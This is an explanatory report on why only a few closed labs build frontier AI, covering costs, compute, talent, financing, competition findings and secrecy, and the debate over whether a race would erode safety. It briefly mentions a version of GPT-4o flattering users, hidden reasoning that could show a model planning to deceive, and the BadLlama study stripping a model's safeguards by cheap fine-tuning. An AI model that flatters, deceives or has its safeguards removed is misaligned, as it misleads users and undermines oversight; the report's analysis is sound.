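# Why a few closed labs build frontier AI, and whether a deliberate race would speed innovation or erode safety

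## What is the dispute about?

A frontier model is an AI model with general capability at or near the highest reached at a given date. The models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, build these models, and most publish little about how they do it. Some people argue that the labs face too little competition and that someone should start a race to speed them up. Opponents answer that developers in a race skimp on safety and expose everyone else to the danger.

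A model stays at the frontier only until better ones overtake it. One measure of capability is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, a little below the two leading models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

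### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect text, images and other data from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they run this data through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. When the model makes mistakes, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, researchers train the base model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want, and keep testing until it meets their specification. Engineers then connect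 the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

A lab can then deploy the model externally, to customers or the public, or internally, for its own staff. Internal deployment often begins before any public release. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use, and outsiders know especially little about these internal systems.

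Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, specialist staff and "compute", which means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. The expense is one reason so few companies try.

Labs spend some of this money on capability research, which makes models able to do more. This includes larger training runs and methods that let a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Labs also spend money on safety work, which includes research, testing and safeguards that make harm from a model less likely. For example, staff map out how criminals might misuse a model or test whether it can help with a cyberattack. Red teams play the part of attackers and look for ways around its safeguards. After release, staff monitor how customers use the model and close the accounts of those who abuse it.

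The two kinds of work overlap. A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product and also causes fewer accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point and concludes that, for many types of accident, fierce competition should push companies to spend more on safety. The paper excludes rare catastrophes from this conclusion. Protection against an event that may never happen gives a company no dependable advantage over its rivals, so companies have only a weak commercial motive to prevent the accidents that could do the most damage.

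### Who builds frontier models in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two leading specialists. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* puts expected 2026 revenue at $53bn for Anthropic and $35bn for OpenAI, but warns that the two count sales differently. Google and Meta build frontier models alongside much larger businesses, as does xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns about 13.7% of it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*.

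China's main developers include Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. How far behind they are depends on the measure. The website Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google, Meta and Anthropic held all ten top places in its general ranking for 16–22 November, and the best Chinese model came 22nd, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth in Arena's ranking for building web pages. OpenAI had no model in the general top ten, but Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. People will therefore disagree about which labs are at the frontier, although any sensible list is short.

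### Few, closed and unpressured

Complaints about the AI industry often conflate three descriptions of its developers as few, closed and unpressured. "Few" refers to the number of suppliers. The developer of a "closed" model keeps the weights private, and usually the training methods and data too, whereas anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A firm is "unpressured" if it can stop improving and still keep its customers and profits, however many competitors it has.

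Each condition can occur without the other two.

- **Few, yet open and under pressure.** China has only a handful of developers near the frontier, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the Chinese industry as heavily open-weight. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware can run it without paying Z.ai. In Arena's November votes it stood six points behind the best Chinese model, a gap small enough for customers to switch with little loss.
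- **Closed, yet numerous and under pressure.** Hundreds of investment funds trade on mathematical models that they guard as closely as any AI lab guards its weights. Their clients can withdraw their money after a bad year.
- **Unpressured, yet numerous and open.** Thousands of American towns run their own water utility. The utilities publish their test results and share their methods, and a household that dislikes its supplier cannot change to another without moving house.

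Few labs build frontier AI, and most of them are closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) surveyed the new flagship models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released in November and found none that customers could download. These facts don't settle whether the labs face competitive pressure. Economists call a market contestable when rivals can quickly take the leader's customers, even if it has few firms, so a market of five closed companies may or may not be contestable.

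### Competition and races

Ordinary competition has no end, so a firm that comes second earns somewhat less and tries again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another capability ranking in November. Google remained in business and had a good chance of retaking the lead.

In a race, the winner gets a reward that the runner-up does not. The standard example in economics is the patent race, in which two firms pursue the same invention and the law gives the exclusive right to the first to reach it. The loser may have done nearly identical work but has nothing to sell. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) bases its analysis of AI on such models.

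Whether AI development is a race in this sense is disputed. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that it has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended when someone planted a flag there, but AI techniques leak to competitors within months, and users switch models according to price and convenience. The best candidate for a finish line is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself and its owner's lead keeps growing. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even this would give a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

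Belief may matter as much as the facts, because a company whose managers think there is a prize for finishing first will race for it whether or not it exists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the leaders of the frontier labs as believing that winning the race to artificial general intelligence (a system that can match people at most intellectual work) would come close to deciding humanity's fate. So "starting a race" can mean creating a real prize for whoever comes first, or persuading the labs that one exists.

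### The argument for starting a race

American politicians already speak the language of racing. Arbel and Tokson collect examples: the White House gave its AI Action Plan the title "Winning the Race", and Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". These speakers have in mind a race between countries, which they believe has already begun, and they mostly want lighter regulation. The argument for starting a race among the labs shares their trust in speed but begins from a complaint about the industry:

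1. Only a few labs can build frontier models.
2. These labs work in secret, so outsiders can neither build on their methods nor see where they are wasting time.
3. The labs are under little competitive pressure.
4. Firms under little pressure innovate more slowly than they could.
5. Frontier AI is therefore advancing more slowly than it could.
6. A race would supply the missing pressure.
7. Starting a race would therefore speed up progress.

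The argument depends heavily on the claim about pressure. As the funds and the water utilities show, that claim does not follow from a small number of firms or from secrecy, so it needs separate evidence. The argument also assumes that faster progress at the frontier is worth having, a value judgement its supporters seldom state.

### The argument against

The opposing argument is older than the present labs' products, and an entry on the discussion site LessWrong compresses it into a sentence: if the gains from a breakthrough go to the group that made it while the risks fall on the whole world, that group has a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. At full length it runs:

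1. Speed and safety draw on the same resources: skilled researchers, compute, and the weeks available before a release.
2. The developer that arrives first keeps most of the gain.
3. The danger from an unsafe model falls largely on other people, including the developer's rivals.
4. Each developer therefore spends less on safety than all of them, and the public, would choose together.
5. A race increases the reward for arriving first, and so increases the cost of every week that a developer gives to safety.
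6. A race therefore lowers safety.

Economists call the shared danger in this argument a hazard externality, meaning the part of the danger created by one developer that falls on others and that the developer therefore leaves out of its calculations. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), include it in a model of two competing firms in which a disaster permanently ends the profits of both, whichever firm was ahead. The claim about shared resources also has a counterpart in theory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that, given a fixed pool of resources, an industry divided among more firms puts more of the pool into speed.

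Opponents of racing usually want labs to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and is therefore a competitor himself, called for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay with five proposals for legislation. Legislation could impose a limit on speed or a safety duty on every competing developer at once, so that no lab loses ground by obeying it.

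The argument can hold even if competition does not always harm safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats racing as a collective-action problem, in which each developer acts sensibly but the combined result is worse than any of them wanted. It adds that legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, goes further and suggests that developers will want to avoid an AI accident comparable to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, because they fear a public and regulatory backlash.

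### Which premises are facts and which are predictions

Several of these premises are factual claims about the present. Observers can count the labs that build frontier models and list what each one discloses. They can also see whether customers leave a lab that falls behind, and whether labs cut prices to win them back. Labs also divide their staff and compute between capability research and safety work, but outsiders can rarely see how.

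The claim that unpressured firms innovate slowly is about firms in general, and economists have tested it in other industries with mixed results. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) notes that competition encourages innovation under some conditions and discourages it under others. The claim that frontier AI is advancing "more slowly than it could" is harder to test. It compares the actual pace with one that nobody has observed, so the actual pace alone cannot prove or refute it.

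The premises about who gains and who suffers are partly factual. People who never used a particular AI system have already suffered from it, as when someone uses an image generator to make fake intimate pictures of them. It is a forecast that a catastrophe would also harm people who never used the system, or that the first developer to reach some future capability would keep most of the gain.

Both conclusions are predictions, and both could be right, since a race could speed up innovation and also erode safety. Someone who expected both effects would still have to decide how much extra danger to accept for a given gain in speed, and could not determine that by measuring the labs.

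## Why can so few companies build frontier models?

The largest obstacle is money. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). It spent $8.95bn on compute in the first half of the year, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Running Claude for paying customers cost only $2.38bn of this. Free access cost at most another $640m, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93bn went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. OpenAI spends more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026.

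Most published cost estimates cover much less, because they count only the final training run of a single model. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites more than $100m for OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and an outside guess of about $1bn for GPT-5. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points out that such estimates usually leave out the trial runs in which researchers look for a design that works. A lab must also keep paying for new models, since rivals overtake each one within months.

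### How high fixed costs favour large firms

Training a model is a fixed cost. A lab pays it before the model has any customers, and it stays the same however much they use the model. Running the model adds a variable cost for every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. The average cost of a million tokens is therefore F/Q + v, where F is the cost of training, Q is the number of tokens sold (in millions) and v is the cost of processing each million.

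Suppose two labs each spend $1bn on a training run and $2 on chips and electricity for every million tokens they process. The small lab's customers use 100 trillion tokens over the model's life, so training adds $10 to the cost of each million and the lab must charge $12 to break even. The large lab's customers use 1,000 trillion, so training adds only $1 per million and the lab breaks even at $3. At a market price of $5, the large lab makes $2bn and the small one loses $700m, although their models may be equally good. The small lab could save money by training a cheaper model, but it would probably then fall behind the frontier.

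General-purpose models also bring economies of scope, meaning one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can check code, edit a report and plan a holiday. Korinek and Vipra note that adapting a model to a particular field costs far less than pre-training it. A company that built a frontier model but sold it only to lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from them.

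Sales then help to pay for the next model. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16bn in the first half of 2025 to $16.29bn in the first half of 2026, and its spending on compute for research and training rose about fivefold. A lab with a tenth of Anthropic's sales would have taken in $1.6bn and needed to spend almost $6bn on research to keep up. Investors would have had to cover the difference.

### Chips and electricity

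Even a rich newcomer cannot buy this much compute at short notice. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and still could not meet its customers' demand. When it runs short, it rents extra compute, which typically costs more per unit. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip most widely used for AI, rose by about 30% in early 2026, probably partly because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

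Few companies sell what the labs need. In 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market and the three largest cloud providers had 74% of theirs, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Korinek and Vipra add that several stages of chipmaking have a single dominant supplier. Nvidia's share of GPUs probably overstates the labs' dependence on it today, because Google, Amazon and AMD now supply AI chips too. Google's chips, called TPUs, make up the largest part of Anthropic's orders, but a lab that switches from Nvidia to TPUs comes to depend on Google, a rival.

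Data centres also need about as much electricity as a city. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. By the OECD's rule of thumb, 1.9 gigawatts is about what 1.5 million American homes use on average.

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's AI compute the frontier labs use. For OpenAI, it calculated how many chips the company's disclosed electrical capacity could power. Press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending gave a similar answer. Epoch AI estimated the world total from chip sales, allowing three to six months for installation. It measured compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

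| Developer | Estimated compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented from cloud companies |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Mostly rented from cloud companies |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps a little under half of Google's 4 million | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI | Meta, with some rented |
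| Whole world, in operation | 12–16 million | |

On these figures, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%, and all five labs probably used less than half. Epoch AI calls the estimates more tentative than its usual data. They also exclude the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including those chips could add as much as five percentage points.

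The labs had therefore not taken all the chips. Much of the remainder served smaller developers, or systems such as the one that chooses posts for Instagram feeds. But to match Anthropic, a newcomer would have had to control 6–8% of the world's working AI compute, and the share left for newcomers may shrink. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

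### The small pool of researchers

Chips are of little use without people who know how to train a model on tens of thousands of them. Researchers need years to acquire this expertise, so in the short run higher pay does little to increase their number and mostly moves them between employers. Korinek and Vipra observe that new labs often have to hire from the leaders at a premium. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay packages. Korinek and Vipra also find that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, because it lets them work on the best models. A lab that is short of chips therefore has more trouble hiring.

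Industry is hiring university staff as well as new graduates. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation.

Some start-ups have given up their researchers to larger companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and agreed to pay Inflection $650m for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in all three deals.

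Scarce talent can also help a new lab. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI researchers who left in 2021 and quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A few people with the right experience could start a frontier lab then if someone paid for their compute, but the same group would need far more money today.

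### Investors who are also suppliers

Anthropic had raised $141bn by October 2026 and still held $131bn of it, according to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the official form of an American prospectus). It needed the money mostly for future spending, having signed contracts worth roughly $800bn for chips and cloud capacity over the coming decade. Some of these contracts depend on conditions, so the final cost could be lower, as The Indian Express notes in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest would cost an average of $103bn a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annualised second-quarter revenue.

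Several of the contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A supplier will sign such a contract only with a customer it expects to be solvent in 2033, and very few start-ups can offer that assurance. Anthropic has since raised a record $81.3bn in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Private sales of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others brought the total to more than $107bn.

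Some of these investors will get much of their money back through sales. The table draws on Tom's Hardware, WGCU and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Company | Its investment in Anthropic | What Anthropic buys |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $13bn, with up to $20bn more agreed | At least $110bn of cloud computing, to 2036 |
| Google | Up to $40bn committed | At least $114.5bn of computing on TPUs, to 2033 |
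| Microsoft | Part of the private share sale | At least $44.9bn of cloud computing, to 2033 |
| Nvidia | Part of the private share sale | Chips, through Microsoft and other data-centre operators |

Daily Sabah describes this as circular financing. It gives a cloud company more reason than an ordinary investor to back a lab, because the lab's success also increases demand for the company's data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their customers while competing with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

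Many of the same companies fund or supply OpenAI. Microsoft had invested close to $14bn by late 2024 and was for a time OpenAI's only cloud provider. In October 2024 OpenAI made its new investors, including Nvidia, agree not to back its rivals. These exclusive arrangements have since loosened. OpenAI now also rents computing power from Google and Amazon. Nvidia has invested in both labs, as has Amazon, which joined OpenAI's $110bn funding round in February 2026.

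A vertically integrated company controls several stages of production. Google designs its own chips, runs the data centres, trains Gemini and builds it into Gmail. Integration can lower prices, because a separate chip-maker and cloud company would each add a profit margin. It also lets a company that owns a scarce input refuse to supply competitors. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5bn of computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI. From early 2027, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

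Owning every stage has not guaranteed the lead, however. In 2017 Google had the money and the data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. But both did so with money from large technology companies, including Google in Anthropic's case.

### What competition authorities have found

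Competition authorities began to examine these ties within a year or so of ChatGPT's release. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. European Union officials also looked into Microsoft's investment. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned that companies with critical inputs might restrict access to them, that firms already powerful in other markets might distort this one, and that partnerships might extend those firms' dominance. Korinek and Vipra describe these steps and a rare joint statement in July 2024, in which the American, British and EU authorities raised similar concerns.

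The later findings were more limited. In January 2025 FTC staff reported that the three partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, make it costly for a lab to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership weakens competition.

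The OECD was still warning in 2026 that preferential partnerships with the leading chip and cloud companies could give a few firms a decisive advantage, but it added that concentration in these markets does not by itself prove harm to competition.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. The labs in the earlier example meet this condition. One lab could supply 1,000 trillion tokens for $3bn, with $1bn going to training and $2bn to processing. Two labs sharing the market would spend $4bn, because each would have to train its own model. If they cut prices towards the cost of processing, neither would recover the $1bn it spent on training, and one might eventually leave the market.

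Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition in 2024, but they warn that the market could later "tip" to one firm or a few, as digital platform markets did in the 2000s. Many platforms lost money for years and closed, and the survivors then earned monopoly profits. Rising training costs reduce the number of AI labs the market can support, while market growth increases it. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

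According to Anthropic's accounts, its compute bill fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, so revenue grew much faster than the cost of serving customers and developing new models. That weakens the case for market tipping, at least for one company over one year. Anthropic's contracts could reverse the trend if its sales slow.

Their other route to monopoly is recursive self-improvement. They think it can begin while people still do much of the research, because a lab with better internal models can already use them to speed up work on the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A prospectus is evidence of what a company's managers expect, but it does not show that any one lab will gain a lasting lead.

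Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, deny that AI is a natural monopoly. They argue first that training costs are small compared with the market they open up. In their example, a company spends $1bn on a training run and about $5bn on serving customers, and brings in more than $10bn of revenue. Unlike in that example, Anthropic's compute for research, training and internal use cost more than serving its customers, about two and a half times as much, but the sum was still only a little over a third of revenue. A market that large can pay for several labs' research, even if one lab could do the work more cheaply.

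The rest of their case rests on three features of the industry.

**Fast followers.** Reaching the frontier is expensive, but Goldstein and Salib argue that matching it six months later is cheap. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of given quality about every eight months, so a $1bn model would cost about $125m to match after two years. Capability also rises slowly with compute. If a model's error rate falls with the twentieth root of compute, for instance, a rival with a tenth of the compute makes about 12% more errors. Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5m on the training run for V3, a model that far outperformed GPT-4.

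Critics reply that the $5m leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib accept this but note that OpenAI's published training costs leave out research too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods. Their case is supported by the growth in the number of companies developing language models, which the OECD put at 9 in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Customers' spending supports it less. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much with it in September 2026 as a year earlier, although they could have downloaded models six months behind for free. Many businesses evidently do not see such models as a substitute. Fast following makes a monopoly over AI in general unlikely, but it does little to increase the number of labs at the frontier.

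**User data gives labs little advantage.** Social networks tend towards monopoly because each new member makes the network more useful to the others. An AI lab might benefit similarly if its users' conversations improved its models and so attracted more users. But Goldstein and Salib argue that labs now make most of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This requires well-designed problems, which a lab's engineers can write without any users. Too much training on users' approval can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people.

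Korinek and Vipra also doubt that user data is the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if extra data soon brings diminishing returns. But reinforcement learning needs a great deal of compute, because the model makes many long attempts at each problem. Revenue from users pays for that compute, so a large lab keeps an advantage even if it learns nothing from its customers' conversations.

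**Market power as a reward for innovation.** Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power would be welcome. A lab that can charge high prices for a few months has a reason to pay for the next advance, and fast followers then force its prices down and make it innovate again. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. This argument is about whether market power does harm, so even if it is correct, a market could still be a natural monopoly.

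Anthropic's accounts fit the first part of the argument. In the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but research and other costs still left it with an operating loss of $693m. The figures do not yet support the second part, because Anthropic had kept only 12 cents a year earlier, so followers have not reduced its margin. The shortage of compute may be part of the reason, since a lab that cannot meet demand has little need to cut its prices.

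## Why do the labs keep their models and research closed?

If rivals can match a frontier model cheaply within months, as Goldstein and Salib argue, its developer has good reason to hide how it was made. Yet AI companies used to publish much of their best research. In 2017 eight Google researchers described the transformer's design, training data and training settings in *Attention Is All You Need*. Google released the code too, and OpenAI, then a small non-profit, built its GPT models on the design. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) explains that technology companies were hiring academics at the time and promised them they could keep publishing.

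### From open papers to closed models

OpenAI broke with this custom in February 2019. Its new model, GPT-2, could write several paragraphs of passable English, and OpenAI withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It still published the model's design and size and released a version less than a tenth as large. It released larger versions over the next nine months while OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse. When it released the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

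In 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but did not release the model's weights. Customers could use the model only through an API, which sent their requests to OpenAI's own servers, where the model ran. OpenAI said that charging for access would help pay for its research, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's technical report described the model's dangers at length but left out its size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, although he expected safety to matter more later.

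Other labs were also becoming more closed. In February 2023 Google told its AI researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post. A year later, Albergotti found that Google had disclosed little about Gemini and that Anthropic published its safety research but withheld its capability findings for competitive reasons. When he asked the head of one large AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the man's expression suggested he thought the question was crazy.

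### Copying and distillation

A lab may pay for hundreds of trial runs to find a training method that a rival could quickly copy from a published paper. Patents offer little protection, because a lab can't see which methods its rivals use inside their data centres. Secrecy protects the investment better, though an employee who knows the method can still take it to a rival.

Rivals can also learn from the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train a small Meta model, Alpaca, to follow instructions. Later research found that such imitations picked up the strong model's style much better than its knowledge. More serious attempts need far more data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek,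 Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

Keeping the weights private does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Labs therefore also hide the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, since a rival could learn more from the reasoning than from the answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Hiding the reasoning also keeps it from outside safety researchers, who could search it for signs that a model is planning to deceive its users.

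### Preventing misuse

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can no longer do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. Gade and colleagues showed in *BadLlama* (2023) that a user can also easily remove the safeguards trained into a model. For less than $200, they further trained one of Meta's Llama 2 models to answer harmful requests while keeping it about as capable as before.

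The case for secrecy turned out to be weak for GPT-2, but it is stronger for newer models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards depend on the company keeping control of the model.

The danger of misuse justifies keeping some weights private, but it doesn't explain why a lab would hide a model's size or the sources of its data. A criminal gains nothing from learning how many parameters GPT-4 has. To justify hiding such details, the labs have to argue that disclosure would help other developers build dangerous models sooner.

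Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigate how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In November 2026, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material "commercially sensitive" and said publishing it would give others a roadmap for going faster.

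Here the commercial and safety reasons for secrecy are fully aligned. Any method that would help a competitor catch up would also speed up the field, so an outsider cannot tell which motive led a lab to withhold it. McCandlish may well be right about the danger, but the argument would justify withholding nearly everything a lab knows about building models, and the lab that makes it always profits from it.

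### Theft by states

A model's weights are stored in a computer file, and a spy who copies it gets the result of a training run that may have cost $1bn. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the research institute RAND, Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights. They judged that keeping out the most capable states would take years of further security work.

Thefts of AI secrets have already happened. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly involved with technology companies in China. He did not take a model's weights, but the case shows that an insider can get valuable information past a lab's defences.

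This is a good reason for a lab to restrict access to its weights and keep quiet about its security. The same precautions keep out commercial rivals, so a lab would want many of them even if no government were interested in its models. The need for these precautions is no reason to withhold the results of its safety tests.

### Lawsuits over training data

Disclosing data sources can invite a lawsuit. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed its training data, including a collection that contained pirated books. Authors cited the list when they sued Meta that July. Meta's Llama 2 paper, published later that month, said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of that paper before the authors sued, so the lawsuit may not have caused the change, but the company's lawyers almost certainly knew of the risk.

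Copyright settlements can be large enough to give labs a reason to hide their training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The evidence that lawsuits encourage secrecy is circumstantial, however. OpenAI's GPT-4 report does not mention legal risk, and Sutskever told The Verge that the company kept its data secret because training data is a form of technology. Unlike the other reasons for secrecy, avoiding lawsuits has no safety argument to support it. The European Union now requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for new general-purpose models, which limits how much they can hide.

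### How competition increased secrecy

The labs became secretive as they began to compete for customers, and Albergotti dates the change to the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. Google had published the transformer earlier, when most of its income came from search advertising and no one was selling a chatbot that threatened it. People who want to start a race tend to treat secrecy as a sign that the labs are sheltered from competition, but this order of events suggests otherwise.

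A company without rivals has less to lose by publishing. AT&T had a monopoly over most of America's telephone service when its Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. Its scientists published their work, and the company, under antitrust pressure, licensed the invention to other manufacturers.

Competition can also make a company more open. A developer that is behind the leaders can give its model away to attract programmers and make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta could release Llama without hurting its revenue because, unlike its closed competitors, it did not earn its money by selling access to models. Secrecy is therefore a poor measure of how much competitive pressure a lab is under.

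### What outsiders cannot see

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project begun at Stanford, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including data, compute and effects on users. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That edition added criteria and several companies, so the fall overstates how much any one company changed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers infer that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little to gain from an excellent one. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, raised its score from 25 to 66 in two years, so a company that wants to disclose more evidently can.

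The labs' unreleased models are harder to assess. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Some delay between training and release is ordinary, since a lab needs time to test a model before selling it. But Anthropic's staff were already using such models for research. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR's estimate of the speedup in the company's overall progress was much lower.

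METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. Someone who looked only at released models could have missed most of this speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models are consistent with a single jump in progress that then continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models are not.

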